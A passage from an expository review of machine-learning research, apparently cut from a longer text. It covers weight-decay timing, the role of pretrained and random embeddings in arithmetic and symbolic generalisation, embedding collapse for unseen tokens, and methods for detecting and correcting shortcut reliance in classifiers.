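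The start of the period is more sharply defined but harder to interpret. When Ali moved the 5,000-step window to begin at step 100 instead of step 0, average accuracy rose from 15% to 61%, and when it began at step 400, accuracy reached 93%. Ali explains this by saying that decay has no effect until the two solutions begin to differ. But the window from step 400 to step 5,400 lies almost entirely within the first 5,000 steps, when decay was supposed to have no effect. Unless the last 400 steps of that window were decisive, strong decay in the first few hundred steps must have done lasting harm. Another of Ali's experiments supports this, since constant decay at slightly less than this strength also ruined accuracy on new pairs at most starting scales.

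It is also unclear how strong the decay was. Under the update rule printed in the paper, decay over a whole window would shrink the weights by only about 6% if nothing else changed them. Either these networks are remarkably sensitive, or the program applied more decay than the printed rule would. With plain gradient descent, where the same rule implies much stronger shrinkage, decay in the second quarter gave 99%, decay in the first quarter 32% and constant decay 52%.

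Ali found no such period in two other tasks. On a remainder task with grokking, the network generalised after about 700 steps with constant decay, but only after about 3,500 when decay was limited to the middle of training. On SCAN, a set of simple commands, the networks got no new combination completely right with any schedule, so there was no rule-based solution that the timing of decay could favour.

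### Conflicting results on small weights

Ali's results on the starting weights seem to contradict those from Shanghai. Ali sets the standard deviation to *s*/√*d*, so a larger *s* means larger weights. With *s* = 1.1, all 12 runs learned the rule, and average accuracy on new pairs was 97%. With *s* = 0.5, only 8 of 12 runs got more than half of the new pairs right, and average accuracy was 64%. For layers with 64 inputs, these values of *s* correspond to γ of about 0.48 and 0.67. Even Ali's smaller weights were therefore larger than those of the γ = 0.8 networks that learned the rule in the Shanghai experiments, yet accuracy was still lower with them than with *s* = 1.1.

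The theories also conflict. Ali analysed a simplified network with fixed embeddings and two paths. The lookup path has a separate table for every pair of operations and learns at a speed that does not depend on the size of the initial weights. The rule path multiplies two trained matrices. The gradient of each matrix is proportional to the other, so when both start small, both learn slowly. Halving *s* makes the rule path four times as slow. In the analysis by Yao, Zhang and Xu, small weights instead hinder learning of the lookup task, because the network must first learn to tell the tokens apart, which Ali's network can do from the start.

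The embedding equation suggests a possible reason why the experiments differ. In the Shanghai tasks, each operation shifts the answers up or down, so each operation token has its own distribution of labels. In Ali's task, every training pair appears with all 16 numbers, and a reshuffling turns 16 different numbers into 16 different answers. Each operation token therefore occurs equally often with every answer, and *P*<sub>s</sub> is the same for all eight. As in the remainder tasks where *M* divides 20, the first step of the staircase doesn't help the network distinguish the operations, and smaller weights should delay learning of the rule. Repeating Ali's experiment with operations that favour different answers would test this explanation.

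## What the embeddings contain before training starts

The experiments on starting weights used random token embeddings, but a network can also start with embeddings from a pretrained model. Arithmetic is a good test of the difference, because language models treat many whole numbers as single tokens. With random embeddings, a network has to learn from its training examples that 16 comes after 15.

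Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained versions of GPT-2 on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". No number was above 260, so each number and each sum was a single token. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, got 54% of new sums right when all its weights started random. When the team gave it the token embeddings of the pretrained GPT-2, kept these fixed and trained the other weights from random values, it got 100% right in all five runs. The largest version got 94.4% when trained from scratch and 99.7% when fine-tuned from the full pretrained model.

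### How waves give exact digits

The pretrained number embeddings contain periodic patterns. Each coordinate of the embedding has a value for every number from 0 to 520, and Fourier analysis splits this list of values into waves of different lengths. In the pretrained embeddings, the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were unusually strong. In the embeddings that GPT-2 learned from scratch on addition, these waves did not stand out.

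A wave with a period of 10 works like a clock face with ten hours. On this clock, 15 is at 5 and 93 is at 3. Adding these positions gives 8, so the sum ends in 8. A rough estimate of the sum's size is then enough to distinguish 108 from other candidates, such as 98 and 118.

A formula makes this precise. When the right answer is 108, a wave with period *T* can give each candidate answer *n* the score

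cos(2π(*n* − 108)/*T*)

The table adds up four such waves with equal weights.

| Candidate | *T* = 520 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 or 109 | 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.99 |

The long wave alone separates 108 from its neighbours by less than 0.0001, so the slightest error makes the answer wrong by one. Adding the short waves puts the neighbours' scores far below that of 108, and the number with the next-highest score is ten away. Errors should then tend to be multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that when the commercial models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, they were always off by a multiple of 10. The GPT-2 trained from scratch was often off by one.

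The team also removed waves from the output of every layer in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Without the short waves, its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%, and without the long ones it fell to 5.9%, so the model needed both.

A network can remove more than 80% of its loss by estimating the size of a sum, before it has learned anything about last digits. If it divides its probability equally among three candidates, one of them correct, its loss is log 3, or about 1.1, compared with about 6.3 for guessing among all 521 numbers. This partial solution is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because it also fails on ordinary test sums.

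The comparison between the two small networks doesn't separate the effect of pretraining the embeddings from the effect of fixing them. The successful network had fixed, pretrained embeddings, while the other network's embeddings could change during training. Testing a third network with fixed random embeddings would show how much each difference contributed.

### Strong waves without usable digits

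*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that the waves alone are not enough to identify a number's last digit. The number embeddings of every language model they examined had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others, but a network can't work out the last digit of 108 from that count.

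The team therefore trained probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding, and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 after training on ordinary text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored about 0. The researchers also trained a transformer on text in which they replaced every number with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies. It scored about 0 too, although the peaks in its embeddings were as clear as those in the first transformer's. When they fine-tuned both transformers on long additions, the one trained on ordinary text learned markedly faster.

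Transformers can also learn a usable code for numbers without pretraining on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on additions of up to nine digits, which the software splits into tokens of three digits each. Every output token is then a sum that wraps around at 1,000, and all the networks developed embeddings from which a probe could read last digits almost perfectly. When each sum fitted into a single token, the task did not require such a code. Of two such runs with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, one eventually generalised and the other never did.

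The same code occurs in newer models and in other tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers inside language models as points on a helix, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight component for size. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a Llama model. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a transformer trained with intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed had a periodic code, while one trained with ordinary fine-tuning had no visible digit pattern.

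### When general-purpose embeddings don't help

Embeddings from a language model contain a great deal of information, but a task may need something else. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tested this on addition that wraps around at 113. They trained a network on 25% of all the pairs of numbers and compared four kinds of embedding:

- One-hot embeddings give each number its own position in a list, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so no number is closer to any other.
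- Binary embeddings write the number in base 2.
- Fourier embeddings consist of waves that fit into 113 a whole number of times.
- GPT embeddings come from an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers.

With the one-hot and GPT embeddings, the network first memorised the training pairs and generalised only much later, a delay called grokking. With binary embeddings, it improved steadily on new pairs. With Fourier embeddings, it reached perfect accuracy on new pairs as soon as it had fitted the training data. Tuning the size of the starting weights did not remove the delay, so their size was not the whole cause.

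The GPT embeddings come from text in which people write numbers in base 10. A code with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suits ordinary addition, but addition modulo 113 needs other periods. That mismatch may be why the GPT embeddings helped no more than one-hot embeddings. Binary embeddings were also specific to the task, since they removed the sharp delay for addition but not for multiplication. Periodic codes have limits too, as *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) found clear frequency peaks in embeddings learned for modular addition and multiplication, but weaker ones for division.

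Choosing Fourier embeddings requires knowing the structure of the task beforehand. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to get good embeddings from the training data alone. They first train a small network until it does fairly well on new examples, then take its embedding table *A* and start the large network with the embeddings

*E* = *AB*

where *B* is a random matrix that converts the small network's embeddings to the size the large one needs. Training can then change both *A* and *B*. In one test, the small network had reached only 30% accuracy on new pairs when the team copied its embeddings into an eight-layer transformer. The transformer then generalised with little delay, and training both networks took less than a fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch.

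A version of the XOR task shows why an imperfect network can be a good source of embeddings. Each input has 80,000 numbers, of which two determine the label and the rest are weak noise. A network with three hidden neurons can classify at most 75% of examples correctly, because the rule needs four. But its weights concentrate on the two numbers that matter, so they turn each input into three numbers with little noise. Xu and colleagues proved that a large network given these three numbers classifies nearly all new examples correctly after a single gradient step. The proof assumes that the small network has learned such weights, as it did in their experiments. A large network trained from scratch fitted its 400 examples by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalise only around the 80th.

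However, the small network must already have learned part of the rule. When the team copied its embeddings before it had begun to generalise, the large network did worse on new examples.

### Names the model has never seen

Some tasks require only that each symbol's embedding differ from the others. "If A then B" and "A" imply B whatever A and B are, so a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to new symbols. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested for this ability by replacing words with random embeddings. In "The dog is happy", position alone is enough to show that "dog" is the noun and "happy" the adjective. The team trained probes to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the activations of BERT models saved at different points in pretraining, then tested the probes on sentences with random embeddings in both positions. Accuracy on these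 sentences rose early in pretraining and later fell to chance. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the activations came to reflect each word's usual role more than its position.

Knowing that "happy" is usually an adjective is useful, but it becomes a shortcut if the model relies on it and ignores the word's position. To prevent this, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, a method developed in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) to help models learn new languages. The method replaces all the token embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, so the model can store little in them and has to rely on context. In an artificial version of the noun and adjective task, networks trained this way handled unseen tokens almost perfectly.

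Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found one reason why networks handle unseen tokens poorly. Their networks use the same vector for a token's embedding and its unembedding, as many language models do. During training, the vectors of tokens that never occur become nearly identical. The model then has difficulty telling two unseen tokens apart, both in its input and when it has to output one of them.

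Their lemma concerns two tokens, *i* and *j*, that are never the right answer in training. If *W*<sub>i</sub> and *W*<sub>j</sub> are their unembeddings, a step of gradient descent changes the distance between them so that

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*) × old distance

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, *r* is the maximum length of the final activations, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Weight decay pulls the two vectors together, and the distance between them must shrink once *p* is low enough that *r*²*p* < λ. The lemma requires the activations to have a maximum length, which normalisation ensures.

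The bound is conservative because it allows for the gradient pushing the two vectors apart. With small steps, the gradient instead brings them closer, because it pushes harder against the token with the higher probability.

Weight decay was probably not the main cause in the team's experiments. Their learning rate was at most 0.0001 and their decay strength was 0.001, so the factor 1 − ηλ would shrink the distance between vectors by at most about 0.5% over 50,000 steps. The vectors also became similar without any weight decay. A shared drift is a more likely cause. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training pushes all such vectors away from the model's final activations, in much the same direction. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to both, raises it to 0.9, although the distance between them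 stays the same. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) had already described such a shared direction among rarely trained tokens in real language models.

### Logic problems with new symbols

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences on generated logic problems. Each problem contained up to 40 rules and some facts about 5 to 20 symbols. A ten-layer transformer had to determine whether a particular symbol was true, writing out the reasoning step by step before it answered. The team varied the number of symbols used in training from 150 to 9,600 and kept 100 others for the test.

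All the networks did well with familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed when the symbol in the question was new. It had learned never to write that symbol's token, because no training example had required it. When a rule contained the new symbol, the network often copied the rule with a familiar word instead of the symbol. Its reasoning then went wrong, and it usually answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

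The team's remedy has three parts:

1. A copying head is an extra attention head that adds the embeddings of selected input tokens to the final activations. Since embedding and unembedding are the same vector, this raises the score of those tokens, including new ones.
2. Training with more symbols makes it harder to rely on particular ones.
3. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, keeps the unseen ones distinct.

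Early in training, networks with a copying head and trainable embeddings could handle one new symbol whether they were trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, but only the network trained on 9,600 kept this ability. They all failed when every symbol was new. Networks with frozen embeddings generalised regardless of how many symbols they were trained on, and those with a copying head were more accurate. Resetting the embeddings also worked if the network had a copying head or was trained on enough different symbols.

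Collapse is only part of the explanation. Networks generalised less well when the team froze or reset only the symbols' embeddings than when it froze or reset all embeddings, and the researchers could not say why. In another test, the team stopped resetting after 10,000 steps, and the unseen vectors collapsed again to a similarity of about 0.9. Networks without a copying head lost the ability to generalise, but most of those with one kept it, so a network can learn to tell even very similar vectors apart.

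Freezing is not a practical remedy for a general language model, because it made models considerably worse at predicting the next token in the team's tests on ordinary web text. New names in real text also usually consist of several familiar tokens, which do not collapse. In a small trial, however, networks did well on new names of this kind at familiar lengths but worse on names even one token longer.

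Google's Gemma 3 models allow a larger-scale test because their vocabulary includes 99 unused tokens reserved for developers. In the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, these tokens' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on their logic problems, using different kinds of symbols. With adjectives or letters, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, but with the unused tokens it needed about 5,000. Collapse may be the reason, but the rest of the model had also never processed these tokens. Separating the two causes would require a run that gave the tokens fresh random embeddings.

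### The same facts in different forms

If embeddings matter so much, a network given the facts in a cleaner form might learn the rule. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, tested this with transformers of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each of the 256 possible scenes contained a left and a right object, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. The networks learned to answer questions about both colours and the left object's shape. Ootani then tested them on the right object's shape, which no training question had asked for.

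Ootani supplied the scene in five forms, including a description in words, a separate code for each property, and a mixture from which the properties were hard to extract. Each form contained all the information needed for a perfect score. None enabled zero-shot composition, which here means combining "shape" and "right" correctly without any examples of that combination. Final accuracy was between 14.6% and 22.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Networks with 25 times as many parameters, longer training and different learning rates did no better.

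The errors were often systematic. Changing the left object's shape tended to change the answer, while changing the right object's shape had almost no effect. The networks had apparently learned that a question about shape concerns the left object, which was true of every such question in training. Because this shortcut was never penalised, the experiment shows what tiny networks do when a lookup is enough to fit the training data, but it does not show that they are incapable of composition.

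The form mattered once training included some questions about the right object's shape. When training included 20% of these questions, networks that received an easily readable form answered 82% to 96% of the rest correctly, while those that received the hard mixture answered 48% correctly. In a further test, Ootani gradually made the code harder to read without changing its length, and accuracy fell from 93% to 34%.

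The first version of the paper also claimed that some readable forms worked better than others because of how the network shared parameters. Ootani withdrew this claim after finding that the difference came from the size of the vectors that carried the scene into the network. The difference disappeared when the scene had its own position in the sequence instead of being added to every token.

### From local facts to a map

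Embeddings can also acquire useful structure that no single training example contains. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise a network of points in which many separate paths lead outwards from one centre. Each fact to be memorised gave only two neighbouring points. They also trained the transformers to name the first point on the path to a given endpoint, using 75% of the paths, and tested them on the rest.

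The transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on new paths, in networks of as many as 50,000 points. A model that stored the facts as a lookup table would have to trace a path back one point at a time, up to ten times, before it could answer. Learning to do this without help at each step should be extremely hard. But the transformers' embeddings had come to work like a map, with the points on the same path close together, so the model could find the right first point by its closeness to the endpoint. This arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained only on neighbouring pairs.

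The usual explanations do not account for the map. In small examples, a lookup table formed within two training steps while the map took about 100, so the map was not easier to learn. The model also had room for a table, since it could memorise the same facts with its embeddings frozen. A mathematical analysis of a simpler model suggests that gradient descent gradually strengthens the broadest patterns in the connections, but the researchers leave open why this happens in transformers. They also warn that such a map may lead a model to infer false associations, because closeness only approximates the facts.

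Freezing the embeddings helped in the logic problems but prevented path-finding here, because the tasks use embeddings differently. Logic symbols only need distinct vectors, and random vectors are already distinct. Path-finding requires storing the paths, and when random embeddings are frozen, the lookup table is the only place left to store them. Freezing worked for addition because the pretrained embeddings already contained the digits.

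### What "locked in" means

The evidence is mixed on whether networks become locked into poor solutions, in the sense that more training on the same data does not help. With one-hot embeddings, the networks of Xu and colleagues eventually generalised on their own, as did one of the two single-token addition runs with AdamW. However, the small GPT-2 had stopped improving at 54%, and Ootani's networks stayed at or below chance however long they trained. For BERT, more pretraining removed an earlier ability to handle new words.

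Changing the embeddings or the data has worked better, but most of these experiments show how to prevent a network from learning the wrong rule rather than how to correct one that already has. Zhou and colleagues gave the small GPT-2 its pretrained embeddings before training began, and did not put them into the network that had settled at 54%. Xu and colleagues also transferred embeddings at the start. Ootani's experiment included the extra questions in the training data from the beginning, so it does not show how many examples a network would need after it had learned the wrong rule.

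Two experiments did start from finished models. Anand and colleagues took GPT-2 large, which did badly on simple logical arguments containing unseen tokens, and fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. At each step they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings, and afterwards restored the original ones. The model then handled unseen tokens much better and did about as well as before with familiar words. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not help. In the other experiment, with Gemma 3, the poor starting embeddings made learning about ten times slower but did not prevent it.

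These results agree with Ali's finding that weight decay late in training could still move a network most of the way to a rule. In each case the solution was stable under ordinary training but shifted when the training conditions changed. But the researchers knew what was wrong and chose the change to address it. For example, replacing tokens with random embeddings discourages a network from relying on particular tokens, but it would do little against a cue such as word overlap, which does not depend on which words overlap.

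## Looking inside trained networks for the unused feature

A network that relies on a shortcut cue is easier to repair if it has also learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Reweighting its existing features may then be enough. If it never learned the core feature, engineers have to retrain its inner layers on data that make the feature worth learning. The network's mistakes can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine its activations or remove the cue from its input to tell them apart.

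In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an image network, pretrained on ImageNet, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but a misleading background often outweighed them in its predictions.

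### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer and froze the rest. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on the frozen layers' output for a small balanced set, in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. To use more of the available data, they repeated the fit ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

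The table compares the result with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do better on whichever group has the highest loss. Accuracies are in per cent for the worst group, with the average in brackets. The cue in MultiNLI is a negation word in the second sentence, which suggests contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
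| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Refitting did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, with a fraction of the compute. Group DRO requires the cue's value for every training example, while refitting requires it only for the small set. The comparison slightly favours refitting, because it trained the new layer on validation data that Group DRO used only to choose settings.

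When the team refitted the layer on balanced training data instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and only 58.0% on CivilComments. The network may have memorised the counterexamples it trained on, so that its activations for them no longer resembled its activations for new counterexamples. Consistent with this explanation, the scores were 89.0% and 66.5% when the team left the counterexamples out of the original training and used them only for refitting.

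*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that refitting changes only the cue's contribution to the output, and that the cue remains as easy to decode from the network as before.

### How much comes from pretraining

The small balanced set could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%. The network must have learned to recognise birds from pretraining or from the main training data.

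On Waterbirds, the unused feature came mostly from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds, and fitted only a last layer. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for the same network after fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that without pretraining, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, very few for learning to recognise birds from scratch. On CelebA, a much larger dataset, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%.

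BERT needed both pretraining and fine-tuning to do well on language inference. Izmailov and colleagues found that, after refitting, its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 37.4% with pretraining alone, 45.4% when trained on MultiNLI from random weights, and 73.8% with both. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

They also tested whether Group DRO teaches a network better features. If it did, refitting the last layer of a network trained with Group DRO should give a better result than refitting the last layer of an ordinary network. On the four datasets in the table, the results differed by less than two points, and the ordinary network did better on two of them. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore came from the weights in the network's last layer.

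### When the last layer is not enough

Refitting can succeed even when the network has not learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Refitting worked well for clothing, but a control network trained only on digits did about as well (92.1%), so general-purpose features were apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress. They worked poorly for cars and trucks, where the control reached 61.4% and the original network again did no better. With 1% counterexamples in training, refitted networks beat the controls on both tasks and came close to the best possible accuracy. A few counterexamples can thus be enough for a network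 to learn the core feature, even if the network still underuses that feature.

Even a learned feature can be hard to separate from the cue in the last layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) examined convolutional networks trained on images that combine photographs with digits. The activations for the two were largely separate until a layer averaged over all positions in the image and mixed them. As a result, refitting the last layer only partly reduced reliance on the digits.

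Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found similar mixing in a network that classified skin lesions. Nearly half the benign training pictures showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Some neurons responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch but to the patch in pictures with one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight on such a neuron's whole output, not on its lesion and patch responses separately.

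Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The benign group was now the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21. Part of the change may have been unrelated to patches. About 12% of the training pictures were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so the new layer probably classified more lesions as malignant overall.

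### Words that move together

Fine-tuning on biased data can also change how a language model represents words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then passed single words through the model and compared its final activations. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "amazingly".

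To measure the shift, the team used a classifier trained on unbiased reviews to rate each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. For "movie", the average change was 67.4 after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training. For "film", which the team had not linked to a label, the average change was 0.03 after either kind of training.

Chew and colleagues concluded that the words had lost their meaning, and that this was the central problem. But the movement in the words' representations may largely be the shortcut itself, measured in a different way. If a classifier treats "movie" as a sign of a negative review, its final activations for that word will tend to resemble those for other negative words, regardless of what the earlier layers still represent.

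Refitting the last layer shows more directly how much information survived. On unbiased reviews that contained "book" or "movie", the biased model scored 53.3%, close to chance. Refitting its last layer on unbiased reviews raised this to 88.9%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unbiased reviews from the start, so most but not all of the information it needed was still there. Penalizing movement of RoBERTa's weights away from their pretrained values during the biased fine-tuning worked slightly better, reaching 91.3%, and needed no unbiased data.

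The team also used the score to look for cues in datasets they had not altered. Human judges considered 40% to 60% of the highest-scoring words spurious. In a set of online comments, the top word was "Canada", which had moved close to insults.

### Arithmetic without one algorithm

Arithmetic has no single core feature to look for, because the intended solution is a procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying. A model might give correct answers without following that procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many narrow rules. They classified individual neurons by when they are active and which answers they make more likely. For example, one neuron is linked to results between 4 and 6 and to results written "005". It favours "5", "005" and "05", but also unrelated numbers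 such as 948.

One neuron this crude could not produce exact answers, but several together could, much as the long and short waves in GPT-2's number embeddings do. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels.

Whether a large enough set of heuristics is still a shortcut depends on where it fails. The heuristics respond to the size and digits of numbers, which are central to arithmetic and not cues that could become misleading. If they give the right answer for every sum up to 1,000, they work as well as column addition in that range. But column addition works for numbers of any length, and a finite set of rules tied to particular results cannot. Someone who expected the model to have learned the general procedure would then see the pattern typical of a shortcut, with high scores on familiar sums and failures on longer ones.

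Training on a wider range of sums could add the missing heuristics, but correcting a model that follows a cue requires examples in which the cue is wrong. A model that writes out its work column by column may follow the general procedure even if it uses heuristics for each step.

### Searching for cues automatically

Like a probe, a refitted last layer shows only that information is present in the network. Researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it. Both kinds of test require a candidate cue because researchers can't, for example, build a balanced dataset without knowing which cue to balance.

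*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, each written as a short computer test, such as whether two sentences share more than two words. Software keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how much this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. Of 100 accepted rewrites checked, 94 kept the right answer.

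BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing shared words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. The pattern that best predicted its label, words such as "always" in the premise combined with words such as "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models. This is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's view that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, slightly more than for two patterns that BERT did rely on. Only 1% of contradictions contain it, so there were probably too few examples for a reliable result.

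None of the 13 sentiment patterns the researchers could test passed. All were lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid", and the classifier's answer hardly changed when other words expressed the same opinion.

On CivilComments, the search found mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that human labellers had marked, but missed "male" and "female". Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so even when an intervention shows that a model uses a feature, people still have to decide whether the model should use it.

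Using the patterns to repair models also gave mixed results. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to build balanced sets and refitted BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues had achieved with human labels. On MultiNLI, refitting lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. The best method on MultiNLI trained the whole model alongside a simple one that was given only the cues, and it raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. The earlier success on MultiNLI concerned negation words, while HANS tests word overlap. BERT's final activations may not contain enough information about who did what to whom for a new last layer to correct that shortcut.

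The search can find only patterns that a language model suggests and that a short test can express, so it misses many cues of topic and style.

### Predicting harm from probes

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to predict from probes alone when a cue will do harm. At each layer, one probe learns to predict the label and another the cue. If their weights are *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub>, the entanglement is the size of their cosine similarity:

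|cos(*w*<sub>c</sub>, *w*<sub>s</sub>)|

In theory, a cue is less likely to affect the answer if the network stores it at right angles to the label's direction, even if a probe can decode the cue perfectly.

Singh fine-tuned the small models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data in which 99% of the examples contained a cue, which was capital letters or a speaker label in film reviews, or word overlap in MultiNLI. Singh measured the harm as the gap between accuracy on test data where the cue gives the right answer and accuracy on data where it is absent or uninformative. For Llama, capital letters produced the highest entanglement, about 0.26 to 0.28 in the later layers, and the largest gap, 51 points. Speaker labels and word overlap had similar entanglement, roughly 0.1 to 0.15, but their gaps were 30 and 15 points. With capital letters, Gemma had higher entanglement than Llama but a smaller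 gap. Entanglement was highest for the most harmful cue in each model, but it did not reliably predict how much harm a cue would do.

Singh also penalised entanglement during training. This raised accuracy on the data without a useful cue by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and cue that involved capital letters or word overlap, but made almost no difference with speaker labels. Four identical gains from separate training runs would be very unlikely, and the extra curves in the plots of repeated runs are labelled "illustrative", so the result needs independent replication. Measuring entanglement also requires examples labelled for the cue, so it cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.
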